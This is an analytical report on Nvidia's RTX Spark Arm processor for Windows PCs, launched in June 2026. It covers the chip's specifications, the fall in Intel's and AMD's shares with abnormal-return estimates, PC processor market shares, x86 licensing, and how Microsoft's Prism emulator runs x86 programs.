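# Intel and AMD after Nvidia's June 2026 entry into Windows PC processors

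## What Nvidia announced in June 2026, and the terms needed to judge it

RTX Spark is a processor for Windows personal computers. Nvidia, the dominant supplier of AI chips to data centres, unveiled it in Taipei on 1 June 2026 and said Microsoft, Dell, HP, Lenovo and others would sell PCs built around it from the autumn. Nvidia had long sold graphics chips for PCs, but these worked beside a main processor that usually came from Intel or its smaller rival AMD. RTX Spark does the main processor's job as well, so Nvidia now competes directly with both companies. Their shares fell the same day.

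Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the audience, "This is going to be the new PC" (Chan and Wu, 2026, *Jensen Huang says Nvidia is ‘reinventing the personal computer’*). The announcement probably surprised few people in the industry. Two days earlier the news site Axios had reported in *Scoop* that such PCs were coming, and the trade press had followed the chip since 2023 under its code name, N1X. Nvidia had also tried Windows devices before. In 2012 its chips ran some of Microsoft's Surface tablets, which used a slimmed-down version of Windows and did not catch on.

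Huang's pitch rested on agents, programs that use an AI model to work through a multi-step task, such as finding and fixing the bugs in a website. Most of the models behind them run in data centres, and heavy users pay by the amount of text processed. Nvidia and Microsoft want more of that work to happen on the PC, where there is no charge for usage and private files can stay on the machine.

### The parts of a Windows PC and the companies behind them

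The CPU, or central processing unit, is the general-purpose processor that runs Windows and most programs. The GPU, or graphics processing unit, was first built to draw 3D images and now also runs AI models. Nvidia's *Introduction* to programming its GPUs explains that a CPU runs a single sequence of operations as fast as possible and can handle a few tens of sequences at once, while a GPU handles thousands at once, each more slowly, but completes far more operations in total. AI models suit the GPU because running one consists mostly of multiplying big tables of numbers, and most of those multiplications can happen in any order. Much ordinary software stays on the CPU because it has steps that depend on the step before.

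A CPU's instruction set is the fixed list of basic commands it can carry out, such as adding two numbers, fetching a value from memory, or jumping to another part of the program. Programmers usually write in a programming language instead, and a compiler translates their code into commands from one particular instruction set. According to Arm's *What is instruction set architecture (ISA)?*, software compiled for an instruction set runs on all processors that share it. The software will not run on a processor with a different instruction set without help.

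Two instruction sets, x86 and Arm, dominate general-purpose computing. Intel's and AMD's PC processors use x86, which Coastal Carolina University's teaching material traces to the Intel 8086 of 1978. Arm belongs to the company of the same name. The two are technically more similar than their rivalry suggests. For example, a University of Illinois course text explains that x86 addition tends to overwrite one of the two numbers with the sum, while Arm tends to put the sum in a third place. Textbooks class x86 as "complex" and Arm as "reduced", but the instructor who wrote the Illinois text had never found that the distinction mattered in their work as a software developer.

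A buyer needs to know whether each program comes in an x86 version, an Arm version or both. Developers wrote most Windows software for x86. Some of it now also comes as a native Arm program, which is compiled for Arm processors. For the rest, an Arm PC relies on emulation, in which Microsoft's Prism software translates the program's x86 instructions into Arm instructions as it runs. Emulation slows programs down, and some fail.

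The business arrangements differ too. Intel designs x86 processors and makes many of them in its own factories. AMD designs them and pays the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make them. Arm licenses its instruction set and ready-made processor designs to other companies for fees and a royalty on each chip sold. For RTX Spark, Nvidia supplied the GPU, and the Taiwanese phone-chip designer MediaTek (2026) lists the CPU, the memory controller and the wireless connection among its own contributions. TSMC makes the chip and Microsoft provides Windows. PC makers choose which processors go into which models. Dell, HP and Lenovo, which are among Intel's and AMD's most important customers, all signed up for RTX Spark.

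### The announced specification

The headline figures from Nvidia (2026) were 20 CPU cores, 6,144 graphics cores, 128 GB of unified memory and 1 petaflop of AI computing. Microsoft's *Introducing a powerful new chapter for Windows PCs* (2026) puts "up to" before the first three figures. That qualifier matters because a lesser version of the chip has 18 CPU cores and 5,120 graphics cores.

A CPU core is a unit that can run a program by itself, so a chip with 20 cores can work on 20 things at once. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Officially Enters PC Market* (2026) describes ten large cores built for speed (Arm's Cortex-X925) and ten smaller ones built to save power (the Cortex-A725). The large design dates from 2024, when it was used in a flagship phone chip. Android Authority's *NVIDIA’s RTX Spark looks like a PC chip* (2026) expected the chip to fall a little short of Apple's and Qualcomm's best in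 tasks that use only a few cores. The core count alone doesn't show whether the chip is faster than Intel's or AMD's, since one company's core may do far more work per second than another's.

The 6,144 graphics cores are much simpler than CPU cores. Nvidia calls them CUDA cores, after the software that lets programmers use its GPUs for work other than graphics. Much of the June coverage compared the chip to Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5070, a desktop graphics card with the same number of cores. That comparison makes the laptop chip look more powerful than it is, because the card alone can draw up to 250 watts, while Nvidia later listed 45 to 80 watts for the entire RTX Spark in a laptop, including the CPU.

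A petaflop is a million billion arithmetic operations a second. Nvidia counts them in FP4, a format that stores each number in four bits and so allows only sixteen values. That is enough for running a compressed AI model and for little else. The DGX Spark, a small Linux desktop already on sale, has a chip closely related to the RTX Spark and the same 1-petaflop rating. Nvidia calls that figure theoretical in a footnote to the DGX Spark's specifications and says that it assumes "the sparsity feature", a way of skipping multiplications by zero in models prepared for the purpose. Sparsity doubles Nvidia's rating for the RTX 5070, from 494 trillion to 988 trillion FP4 operations a second.

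RTX Spark has the same number of cores as the RTX 5070, from the same GPU generation, so its petaflop figure was almost certainly calculated the same way, and an ordinary model could reach at most half of it. Comparing it with an NPU, the small, low-power AI processor that Microsoft requires in Copilot+ PCs, calls for a larger reduction, because makers usually rate NPUs in 8-bit operations without sparsity. By that measure, the RTX 5070 performs 247 trillion operations per second, about a quarter of RTX Spark's headline figure, though that would still be a lot for a thin laptop. RTX Spark machines also have an NPU.

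Unified memory is the more unusual feature, at least in a Windows laptop. A PC with a separate graphics chip normally has one store of memory for the CPU and a smaller one for the GPU. An AI model too big for the GPU's memory runs much more slowly because data must keep moving between the two. In RTX Spark, both processors share a single pool. Nvidia's example was a model with 120 billion parameters, the numbers that a model acquires in training. At four bits each, these fill 60 GB, and the model needs more memory for working space and for parts kept at higher precision. Android Authority gives about 80 GB for GPT-OSS 120B and 83 GB for Nvidia's own Nemotron 3 Super. Either would fit in 128 GB with room for Windows, but not in 32 GB or 64 GB, so only the best-equipped and most expensive machines have the ability that Nvidia advertised most.

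RTX Spark's shared memory pool is large but slower than the RTX 5070's own memory. Stratechery's *The Nvidia AI PC, Project Solara, Microsoft AI* cites a memory bandwidth of up to 300 GB a second, which is the rate at which data can move between memory and processor. The RTX 5070 has 672 GB a second. (Some coverage mentions 600 GB a second for RTX Spark, but that is the link between its CPU and GPU halves.) Bandwidth limits how fast a language model can write, because the model produces one token, or short piece of text, at a time, and the chip has to read the parameters involved for each one. Reading all 80 GB each time at 300 GB a second would allow fewer than four tokens a second. Many recent large models reduce the amount of reading by using only a small share of their parameters for any one token.

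TSMC makes RTX Spark with its 3-nanometre process. The term "3-nanometre" names a manufacturing generation and no longer measures any part of the chip. Newer generations pack transistors more densely and use less power for the same work, which helps explain how a GPU this large fits into a slim laptop. The process gives Nvidia no lasting edge, because TSMC also sells it to other chip designers.

| | RTX Spark, full version | GeForce RTX 5070 desktop card |
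|---|---|---|
| Graphics cores | 6,144 | 6,144 |
| Memory | Up to 128 GB, shared with the CPU | 12 GB, for the GPU alone |
| Memory bandwidth | Up to 300 GB a second | 672 GB a second |
| Power | 45–80 W in laptops, 140 W in desktops, CPU included | 250 W, CPU not included |
| TSMC process | 3-nanometre | 4-nanometre |

Commentators disagree about whether RTX Spark is the right chip for agents. Stratechery found it underwhelming because an agent on a PC needs a fast CPU and can call on a model in the cloud, whereas RTX Spark gives much of its area to graphics cores that are weaker than the cloud's. The argument for the chip is mostly about money. Axios noted that businesses were starting to struggle with the computing bills that agents run up, and Arm's Chris Bergey, in *Arm-based NVIDIA RTX Spark is redefining PCs for the agentic era*, argued that running models on the device makes costs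 lower and more predictable. Bergey is not neutral, since Arm earns a royalty on every chip. Stratechery's objection also leaves out video editors and game players, who would want a big GPU in a thin laptop even if they never ran an agent.

### Makers, dates and prices

Nvidia named ASUS, Dell, HP, Lenovo, Microsoft and MSI as the first PC makers to use the processor, with Acer and GIGABYTE to follow. The Shortcut's *Nvidia RTX Spark ARM processor promises to power a new generation* (2026) reports at least 30 laptops and 10 desktops in development among the eight companies. The laptops have screens of 14 to 16 inches, and the thinnest is 14 millimetres thick. Microsoft's is the Surface Laptop Ultra, and Dell's is a "Creator Edition" of its XPS 16.

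Nvidia promised an autumn launch and broadly kept to it. In September it confirmed an October start. Compact desktops from ASUS, Dell and MSI went on sale on 18 November (Walker, 2026, *NVIDIA RTX Spark Compact Desktops Out Now*), with those from Acer, GIGABYTE, HP and Microsoft still to come.

These laptops are at the expensive end of the market, although Nvidia gave no prices in June. Tech Times' *NVIDIA RTX Spark Brings Blackwell AI To Windows Laptops This Fall* (2026) reported a leaked Morgan Stanley estimate of $1,799 to $2,899. Windows Central's *NVIDIA confirms RTX Spark configurations and availability* later suggested that the lower-end version of the chip would bring some laptops closer to $2,000. Nvidia said later versions would cover a wider range of prices, and Huang showed a roadmap with new chips in 2028 and 2030. Those later chips may matter more to Intel and AMD than the first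 one, because most PC buyers would not consider a laptop at these prices.

### What Nvidia held back

In June, Nvidia declined to compare RTX Spark with any rival's current or planned chip, and said it would do so when the machines were ready for sale. Its performance claims are hard to use. It said demanding games would run at more than 100 frames a second, but only with DLSS, its software for filling in parts of the picture with AI, so the figure does not show how fast the chip can run games without that software. It also said Adobe's Photoshop and Premiere would run AI and graphics work twice as fast once rewritten, but did not say what it was comparing them with. Microsoft promised "all-day battery life" based on its own tests of pre-release units. Independent measurements would not be available until the autumn.

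Bloomberg's report *Nvidia taking on Intel, AMD with new AI chip for computers*, which ran in the Miami Herald, described a chip aimed at loosening the "stranglehold" of Intel's technology on the PC. That technology is x86, which AMD also uses, so the challenge extends to AMD. Bloomberg had good reason to take it seriously, because Nvidia's sales in its latest quarter roughly equalled those of Intel and AMD combined for the whole previous year. But Bloomberg also noted that Microsoft and the phone-chip company Qualcomm had already promoted Arm-based Windows PCs for over a year, with limited effect. Nvidia had also agreed in September 2025 to invest $5 billion in Intel and develop PC chips with it, which suggests that it did not expect to ruin Intel.

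The rest of this report examines how much of Intel's and AMD's PC business an expensive Arm chip can take, and how soon. It starts with the share price falls of 1 June, which are the earliest evidence and the easiest to misread. It then covers the software that ties Windows PCs to x86, and the weak sales of Microsoft's earlier AI PCs, which had many of the same backers. Test results from the autumn show whether the new machines are good enough to overcome those obstacles. The report then estimates how much revenue Intel and AMD have at risk, and assesses whether their own new chips and deals protect it.

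## How to read the fall in Intel and AMD shares

On 1 June 2026 Intel's shares closed 4.7% lower and AMD's 1.2% lower. In theory a share price reflects all the profit that investors expect a company to make, so a fall on the day of a rival's announcement gives some idea of the damage they expect. It is a rough guide here because both companies also sell chips for data centres, and in 2026 news about AI data centres moved their shares much further than news about PCs did.

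### What happened on 1 June

Huang spoke in Taipei hours before the New York market opened. Intel and AMD shares at first fell by similar amounts, but by the close AMD had won back most of its loss and Intel had not. News stories written earlier in the day would therefore lead a reader to conclude that investors saw the two companies as equally exposed. Sophia, in *Intel, AMD and Qualcomm slip after Nvidia launches new AI PC chip*, reported falls of about 4% for both before the opening, and Chan and Wu reported falls of more than 3% for both in early trading. Financial News' *NVIDIA and Micron Lead the Rally as Records Fall* (2026) gives the day's lowest and closing prices.

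| | Before opening | Early trading | Day's low | Close | Closing price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | −4.4% | over −3% | −7.3% | −4.67% | $109.33 |
| AMD | about −4% | over −3% | −5.7% | −1.16% | $510.13 |
| Qualcomm | about −8% | – | – | −7% to −9% | – |
| Nvidia | +1.8% | nearly +4% | – | +6.26% | $224.36 |
| Arm | +13.5% | – | – | +15.73% | $408.87 |
| Microsoft | +3.1% | – | – | +2.28% | $460.52 |
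| Apple | about −1% | – | – | −1.84% | $306.31 |
| S&P 500 index | – | – | – | +0.26% | – |
| Nasdaq Composite index | – | – | – | +0.42% | – |

The closing figures are a better guide than the premarket ones. Few people trade before the market opens, so a small number of orders can move a price a long way. By the close, investors have also had a full day to read the details.

Qualcomm's shares fell more than Intel's. The Chinese-language newsletter samuel6788 reports a fall of about 7%, while QuantBrainAI's *Weekly Market Pulse* reports one of up to 8.8%, with a rebound two days later. Qualcomm was already selling Arm processors for Windows PCs, so Nvidia's chip competes most directly with its products. But Qualcomm earns far more from phones than from PCs, and lost laptop sales alone seem unlikely to be worth 7% of the company. Some investors probably overreacted, and they may have done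 the same with Intel.

### Intel's and AMD's abnormal returns

An abnormal return is a share's move on a day minus the move one would expect from the market as a whole. Economists use it to estimate what a single piece of news did to a company's value. The calculation for one day is:

abnormal return = share's move − (sensitivity × benchmark's move)

The benchmark is an index that represents the market. The sensitivity, or beta, is how much the share usually moves when the benchmark moves by 1%. A proper study would estimate beta from daily prices over several months before the announcement, but a few days when chip shares moved sharply are enough for a rough figure.

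The benchmark here is the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies. On 5 June the index fell 4.2% (Axios, *Chips sector bloodbath drags Nasdaq down 4.2%*, 2026) and AMD fell 11% (Reuters, *US listed chipmakers' slump erases $1.3 trillion in stock market value*, 2026), about 2.6 times as much. On 20 November, when the index fell 5.28%, *November Nightmare on Wall Street* (Mazzola, 2026) reported that AMD fell 13.3%, about 2.5 times as much. Chip shares led the market down on both days, so 2.5 is probably too high for an ordinary day. It can be used as an upper limit for AMD, and for Intel too, since no better figure is available.

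The Nasdaq rose 0.42% on 1 June. With a sensitivity of 2.5, each share's expected rise was 1.05%. Intel fell 4.67%, so its abnormal return was −4.67 − 1.05, or about −5.7%. AMD fell 1.16%, so its abnormal return was about −2.2%.

A broad index makes little difference to Intel's result, because broad indexes hardly moved that day. An index of chip companies, usually the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, might matter more. AMD tracks that index closely. Its sensitivity was about 1.1 on 5 June, when the index fell 10.3%, and on 8 June AMD rose 5.1% while chip shares in general rebounded by a little over 5% (QuantBrainAI's *Daily Market Roundup* (2026)), so a sensitivity of 1 is close enough. Stockopedia's *US STOCKS-Wall St ends higher, boosted by tech gains, US-Iran peace hopes* reports that the index rose on 1 June. The last two rows below show the results if it rose by 1% or by 3%.

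| Benchmark | Its move | Sensitivity | Intel's abnormal return | AMD's abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | +0.26% | 1 | −4.9% | −1.4% |
| Nasdaq Composite | +0.42% | 1 | −5.1% | −1.6% |
| Nasdaq Composite | +0.42% | 2.5 | −5.7% | −2.2% |
| Chip index, if up 1% | +1% | 1 | −5.7% | −2.2% |
| Chip index, if up 3% | +3% | 1 | −7.7% | −4.2% |

Comparing Intel with the chip index removes whatever lifted all chip companies that day, but it also counts part of Nvidia's gain as a loss to Intel. Nvidia is one of the index's largest members, and RTX Spark helped push its shares up 6%, which raised the index. The ideal benchmark would be a group of chip companies with no stake in PC processors. Without one, a range of about 5% to 6% for Intel and 1.5% to 2.5% for AMD seems fair, though both figures should be higher if chip companies unconnected to PCs had a very good day. Some clearly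 did, including the memory maker Micron, which rose 6.6%.

AMD's figure is too small to mean much. AskFuzz's *S&P 500, Nasdaq rise as Nvidia leads semiconductor surge* (2026) describes AMD as gaining more than 6% on some days and losing over 7% on others, and Intel gained 10.6% on one day during the same rally. Researchers usually want an abnormal return to be at least twice the share's typical unexplained daily move before they attribute it to the news. If that typical move was 3% for both shares, the threshold would be 6%, and Intel's fall would be just below it and AMD's well below it.

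### What the fall amounts to in lost profit

Intel's share price fell by $5.35. The company has about 5 billion shares, so its market value fell by about $27 billion. AMD's share price fell by $5.97. *AMD Shares Drop After $5B Intel–Nvidia Alliance Targets AI and PC Markets* (2025) valued AMD at about $251 billion when its shares cost $154.79, which implies about 1.6 billion shares. At that share count, AMD's market value fell by nearly $10 billion on 1 June.

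These sums are easier to judge as yearly profit. If investors want a return of 8% a year and a company's yearly profit is permanently lower by a fixed amount, the company's value falls by that amount divided by 0.08. Intel's $27 billion fall is therefore equivalent to losing about $2.1 billion of profit a year, and AMD's fall of nearly $10 billion to losing about $0.8 billion a year.

Those are large figures for one range of expensive computers. If Intel made $100 after tax on the processor in each laptop, a generous assumption, it would have to lose 21 million sales a year to be $2.1 billion worse off. It could also lose that much without losing any sales, by cutting prices to stop Dell or HP from switching. New competitors often force such price cuts, which wouldn't show up in a count of RTX Spark machines sold.

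The estimate of lost profit depends about as much on the assumptions as on the share price. At a discount rate of 10%, Intel's $27 billion fall in market value implies a loss of $2.7 billion a year. If the lost profit grows by 3% a year, as it might if Nvidia's later chips reach cheaper machines, the first year's loss need only be $1.3 billion. If the loss is delayed by three years, it has to be $2.7 billion a year once it starts. Abnormal returns give higher estimates than the actual share falls. Using the Nasdaq as the benchmark, with a sensitivity of 2.5, the implied loss is $2.6 billion a year for Intel and $1.5 billion for AMD. The AMD figure is nearly double the estimate from its actual share fall.

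The share prices suggest that investors expected a lasting loss of perhaps $2–3 billion a year at Intel and about $1 billion a year at AMD. These estimates assume that the whole fall was about PC chips and that investors had not anticipated Nvidia's entry, and either assumption could be wrong.

### What else was in the price

The trade press had been writing about Nvidia's chip since 2023, and a share price reacts only to the part of the news that investors did not already expect. If investors had thought the launch 50% likely, Intel's share price would already have reflected half of the damage, and the full effect would be twice the $27 billion fall. If they had thought it 80% likely, the full effect would be five times as large as the fall, about $134 billion. That is hard to believe for a chip that starts at the top of the market. A better explanation may be that investors expected an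 Nvidia PC chip, but not one with Microsoft's full support and the biggest PC makers already signed up, and that the fall reflects their surprise at those details.

Axios revealed the plan on a Saturday, and New York trading was closed until Monday. Monday's share prices were therefore the first to reflect both the leak and the announcement, so the leak makes the fall only slightly harder to interpret.

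A more serious problem is that Huang talked about servers in the same speech. According to Chan and Wu, he called Nvidia's new Vera CPUs for data centres "our new major growth driver", and they were already in full production, with Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI among the early customers. Intel and AMD also sell data-centre CPUs, so an investor who sold Intel that morning may have been reacting to Vera rather than to the laptop chips, and we can't separate the two effects from the closing price. Intel launched a server processor, the Xeon 6, on the same day, but according to Stocktwits' *INTC, AMD Slide Premarket After Nvidia Unveils New PC Processor* (2026), the Nvidia news overshadowed it.

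Nvidia's own gain suggests that investors were reacting to more than the PC news. With about 24 billion shares, Nvidia added over $300 billion in value that day, more than eight times what Intel and AMD lost together. At the same 8%, that gain corresponds to about $25 billion of extra profit a year. Nvidia might win some customers from Apple and Qualcomm, and some people might buy a PC they would not otherwise have bought, but it is hard to see those sales adding $25 billion in annual profit. The server news probably accounts for part of the gain. Some of it might also be catching up, since the Miami Herald noted that Nvidia's shares had lagged behind the chip index in 2026 despite the company's faster growth. Microsoft's gain was not due only to RTX Spark either, because software shares in general were recovering.

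Intel's shares had also roughly tripled in 2026 before they fell. They began the year at about $37, based on figures in *Intel Is Down 58% From Its 52-Week High* (Moadel, 2026), and cost $114.68 on the Friday before the announcement. The loss on 1 June erased only 7% of that gain. AMD's shares had more than doubled. The chip index was up over 81% for the year, according to Sophia, against about 11% for the S&P 500.

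The earlier rise in Intel's share price inflates the estimate of lost profit. Moadel attributes that rise, in 2026, to Intel's data-centre business. A 4.67% fall applies to everything investors value in the company, including factories and server chips that RTX Spark doesn't affect. At January's share price, the same percentage fall would have reduced Intel's market value by under $9 billion, equal to about $0.7 billion of profit a year. PCs had almost certainly not become three times as profitable in five months. The fall in dollars was larger mainly because investors had become more optimistic about data centres.

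### Earlier reactions to Nvidia's PC plans

Investors had reacted to this chip once before, on 23 October 2023, when Reuters and then Bloomberg reported that Nvidia was working on an Arm-based PC processor. Intel fell over 3% and AMD over 1%, while Nvidia rose 5%, Arm nearly 7% and Microsoft 2% (Meyer, 2023, *Intel’s in trouble as Nvidia and AMD reportedly prepare Arm-based desktop CPUs*). Apart from Arm's, the moves were close to those of June 2026.

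AMD's fall in 2023 is odd because the same reports said AMD was also preparing an Arm chip for PCs. Meyer suggested that investors were nervous about AMD facing Nvidia in yet another market. The reports expected the chips in 2025, but Nvidia's arrived in October 2026, so anyone who sold Intel shares in 2023 for fear of lost PC sales sold three years early.

Intel fell further in 2026 than in 2023, which is somewhat surprising because much of the news was old by then. One reason may be that the 2023 reports described a plan Nvidia could still have dropped. By June 2026 the chip was finished and PC makers were preparing dozens of models. If both falls were reactions to the same threat, they can in principle be added together, which puts the total effect on Intel's value closer to 8% than to 5%. The 2023 fall was much smaller in dollars, though, because Intel was worth so much less then.

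In September 2025, Intel's shares rose nearly 30% on its $5 billion deal with Nvidia, about six times the percentage they lost in June 2026. *AMD Shares Drop After $5B Intel–Nvidia Alliance Targets AI and PC Markets* reported that AMD was down 5% before the market opened but only 2.75% that afternoon. Jordan Klein, an analyst at the bank Mizuho, called the deal "BAD FOR AMD". AMD's shares then more than tripled in the eight months to the end of May 2026, so the first day's fall did not predict where they would go. Klein may still have been right that the deal hurt AMD, since a company can lose in one market while gaining far more in another.

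AMD's shares fell both when Nvidia became Intel's partner and when it became Intel's competitor. Each time, the early fall was at least roughly twice the later one, so early headlines about AMD's share price deserve particular caution.

The 2025 deal also gave Nvidia a stake in the company it was about to challenge. Nvidia agreed to buy about 215 million Intel shares at $23.28 each. On a holding of that size, Intel's fall on 1 June meant a paper loss of a little over $1 billion, which was trivial compared with Nvidia's own gain.

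### The shares from June to December

AMD recovered its loss within three days. Its shares rose from $516.10 before the announcement to about $524 on 4 June. The 4 June price is calculated from the 8 June close of $490.33, which followed an 11% fall on 5 June and a 5.1% rise on 8 June.

The fall on 5 June was far bigger than the one on 1 June, and Axios and Reuters attributed it to causes unrelated to PCs. Broadcom, which makes AI chips for data centres, had disappointed investors with its forecast. A strong jobs report then pushed up interest rates, which makes it more expensive for AI companies to borrow and build. The chip index had its worst day since March 2020. AMD's 11% fall is almost exactly what its usual sensitivity to that index would predict, leaving almost nothing for RTX Spark to explain. Chauhan reported in *Chip stocks plunge, but bargain-hunters limit scale of tech rout*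 that the index fell another 7.9% on 23 June, from record highs.

Intel took longer to recover but then rose further. By 29 June it was 15% above its price before the announcement. The next day it touched $142.35 (Hupp, 2026, *Intel (NASDAQ:INTC) Trading Up 6%*), a price it had not exceeded by early December. In late September, weeks before the first RTX Spark machines were due, it was still trading at $127.39 (Bannon, 2026, *Intel (NASDAQ:INTC) Shares Climb 3.9%*).

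AMD's later prices come from EconoTimes' *Advanced Micro Devices Shares Rise 3.12%, Remain Below Nov. 12 High* (2026) and *AMD Trades at $448.31 After $42.12 Intraday Drop on Dec. 4* (2026). Intel's price for 3 December comes from the German market note *Intel Aktie* (2026).

| Date | Share | Price | Change since 29 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 May, close | Intel | $114.68 | – |
| 29 May, close | AMD | $516.10 | – |
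| 8 June, close | AMD | $490.33 | −5% |
| 29 June, close | Intel | $131.72 | +15% |
| 30 June, high | Intel | $142.35 | +24% |
| 24 September, in trading | Intel | $127.39 | +11% |
| 6 October, record high | AMD | about $658.52 | +28% |
| November low | AMD | $370.40 | −28% |
| 27 November, close | AMD | $418.68 | −19% |
| 2 December, in trading | Intel | $59.68 | −48% |
| 3 December | Intel | $63.06 | −45% |
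| 3 December, close | AMD | $490.43 | −5% |
| 4 December, in trading | AMD | $448.31 | −13% |

The recovery in June does not prove that investors had stopped worrying about RTX Spark. After a few days, other news has affected a share price too much for anyone to isolate the effect of one announcement. Intel's shares might have reached $150 in June if Nvidia had stayed out of the PC market.

Intel's shares roughly halved between late September and early November 2026, including a sharp fall after its October results. Nvidia's RTX Spark machines are unlikely to have caused this, although its partners were due to start selling them in the same weeks. AMD sells x86 processors to the same PC makers and faces the same new rival, yet its shares set a record on 6 October and still reached $594 on 12 November. Intel depends more on PCs than AMD does, so one would expect its shares to suffer more,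 but not to halve while AMD's stayed above their May price.

AMD's slump came in the second half of November, when AI shares fell across the market. Mazzola lists many causes for the sell-off, and PC processors are not among them. Investors doubted that AI companies could keep financing their data centres, and Anthropic's shares had plunged after its stock market debut. The Democrats' victory in the midterm elections raised fears of more opposition to data-centre construction. AMD also faced questions about its ties to blacklisted Chinese firms, and interest rates looked likely to rise. Nvidia fell 14% on 20 November, slightly more than AMD.

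AMD had regained much of that loss by 3 December, then fell almost 9% the next morning. The cause this time was a report that OpenAI, which has a major deal with AMD, was behind its quarterly revenue target (International Business Times' *AMD Stock Tumbles Nearly 8% as Report on OpenAI Revenue Shortfall* (2026)). The drop was about seven times AMD's closing loss on the day Nvidia entered the Windows PC processor market.

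## What keeps Windows PCs on x86, and what the four companies change

Processor sales are a better guide than share prices to how exposed Intel and AMD are to an Arm-based rival, because too many other things affect share prices. Nearly all Windows PCs still have an x86 processor, partly because of patents, old programs, company buying habits and the range of chips that Intel and AMD sell. Nvidia, Microsoft, Arm and MediaTek can weaken some of these factors much more than others.

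### How many PCs use x86

Mercury Research, a firm that tracks processor shipments, estimated that Arm chips made up 14.4% of PC processors in the first quarter of 2026, as TechSpot (2026) reported. The other 85.6% were x86 chips, about 70% of them from Intel and 30% from AMD. But most of the Arm chips went into Apple's Macs, and Mac sales are poor evidence of whether Windows buyers will accept Arm.

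Mercury gives no separate figure for Arm-based Windows PCs, as the German news site heise notes in *AMD takes further x86 market share from Intel*, but subtraction gives a rough one. Bouchard and Ngatia (2026), of the research firm IDC, counted 65.6 million PCs shipped in the first quarter. IDC counted 6.2 million Macs, or 9.5% of the total, according to MacRumors' *Apple Mac Shipments Grew 9% in Q1 2026, Outpacing Overall PC Market* (2026). Subtracting the Macs from Arm's 14.4% share leaves about 5% for Arm-based Windows PCs and Arm-based Chromebooks, the cheap laptops that run Google's ChromeOS.

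Mercury counts chips delivered to PC makers and IDC counts finished PCs, so the subtraction needs a check. Jon Peddie Research (2026), which also tracks chip shipments, puts x86 PC processors at 60.8 million in the third quarter. (Adding its server figure gives the 68.93 million in Tom's Hardware's *Intel reclaims overall CPU market share for the first time since 2025*.) Its growth rates imply about 57.5 million in the first quarter. If those were 85.6% of the market, there were about 9.7 million Arm chips, and about 3.5 million of them, again about 5% of the market, were not in Macs.

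| Processors in new PCs, first quarter of 2026 | Approximate share |
|---|---|
| Intel (x86) | 60% |
| AMD (x86) | 25% |
| Apple (Arm, in Macs) | 9.5% |
| Other Arm chips, in Windows PCs and Chromebooks | 5% |

If all 3.5 million chips had gone into Windows PCs, x86 would still have had about 94% of the Windows market. Some went into Chromebooks. If Chromebooks took half, x86's share was about 97%.

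RTX Spark went on sale in October, too late to be included in any of these figures. *MacBook Neo Helps Apple Gain PC Market Share Despite Shipment Decline* (Levytam, 2026) reports that Macs had 9.8% of PC shipments in the third quarter. News stories from November also give Intel 66.1% of the x86 market in that quarter, a figure that *AMD Snatches More Server CPU Share As Intel Rallies In Desktop Market* (Lilly, 2026) attributes to Mercury. That figure covers servers and game consoles as well as PCs and excludes Arm, so it is of little use for judging RTX Spark.

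AMD took more of the market from Intel in one year than Windows on Arm has won in its whole history. AMD's share of x86 PC processors rose from 23.9% to 30.3% in the year to the second quarter of 2026. In laptops, where Nvidia is concentrating, CRN's *Intel’s CPU Market Share Falls To 31-Year Low* reports that AMD gained 8.4 points, to reach 28.9%.

Part of the reason was that Intel couldn't make enough chips. Its total x86 shipments fell more than 10% year over year in the first quarter of 2026, while AMD's rose nearly 17% (HotHardware). PC makers short of Intel processors could have bought more from Qualcomm, but Arm's share of all PCs, Macs included, rose only from 13.6% in the third quarter of 2025 to 14.4% in the first quarter of 2026. PC makers seem quite willing to switch from Intel if they can stay on x86.

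### The right to make x86 chips

Intel holds the rights to the original x86 instruction set. AMD invented the 64-bit version that nearly all current programs use, and the two companies license their patents to each other. AMD has this position because IBM wanted a second supplier for its personal computers in the early 1980s. Taiwan's VIA also has a licence but sells hardly any PC processors outside China.

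Nvidia has no such licence. In 2011 Intel agreed to pay Nvidia $1.5 billion to end a dispute over other patents, but the agreement expressly excluded x86 processors. Patents last about 20 years, so the oldest instructions are now free to copy, but Intel and AMD keep adding new ones that software comes to need. Current versions of Windows 11, for example, will not start on a processor that lacks certain instructions from 2008.

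Nvidia can enter the market through Arm, which licenses its technology to any company and offers ready-made core designs that save years of work. MediaTek has long built low-power phone and Chromebook chips from such cores, and Nvidia credits it with contributing to the chip's "power efficiency, performance and connectivity". Nvidia had designed Arm chips before and could probably have built a PC processor without MediaTek, but it would have needed more of its own engineers at a time when data-centre chips earned far more.

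Arm's same openness gives Nvidia little protection from competitors. Qualcomm already sells Arm processors for Windows, and MediaTek could sell one under its own name. A company that succeeds with Arm can expect others to imitate it, whereas Intel and AMD compete only with each other in x86.

### How an x86 program runs on an Arm PC

Permission to make a chip is of little use unless the chip can run the programs people own. In 2012, Windows RT, the operating system on Nvidia's earlier tablets, could not run ordinary x86 programs. Microsoft added an emulator for 32-bit programs in 2017, extended it to 64-bit programs with Windows 11 in 2021, and introduced the current emulator, Prism, in 2024.

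Prism translates a program in small pieces while the program runs:

1. The user opens an x86 program. A label in the file identifies its instruction set, and Windows loads Prism along with it.
2. Prism takes a block of x86 instructions, usually a short run that ends where the program may jump elsewhere, and writes a block of Arm instructions with the same effect.
3. The processor runs the Arm block. Prism keeps a copy in memory, so a loop that repeats a million times needs translating only once.
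4. A Windows service stores translated blocks on the disk. The next time the user opens the program, Prism can reuse them instead of starting again.
5. When the program asks Windows to open a file or draw a window, it calls code that Microsoft has already compiled for Arm. That part of the work runs at full speed.

Stored translations reduce the startup delay, but the translated program is still usually slower than a native one. One x86 instruction can add a number to a value in memory, while Arm needs three instructions to fetch the value, add the number, and store the result. Many games and video programs also use AVX, a group of x86 instructions that work on 256 bits of data at once. RTX Spark's Arm cores handle 128 bits per instruction, so Prism has to replace each AVX instruction with at least two. Until 2025, Prism could not translate AVX, and some programs that needed it would not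 start.

The order of memory operations causes a subtler problem. When one x86 core writes several values to memory, the other cores see them arrive in the order in which it wrote them. Arm allows them to arrive in a different order, which can let the processor work faster. A program that divides its work among several cores may depend on the x86 order even if its developers never thought about it. An emulator has to add instructions that enforce this order, and they slow the processor down. Without them, the program may occasionally crash for no apparent reason.

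Some programs also generate new code as they run. Web browsers, for example, do this to speed up the scripts on a page. Storing translations on disk helps little with this code, because it may be different each time. This is one reason a native browser matters so much on an Arm PC.

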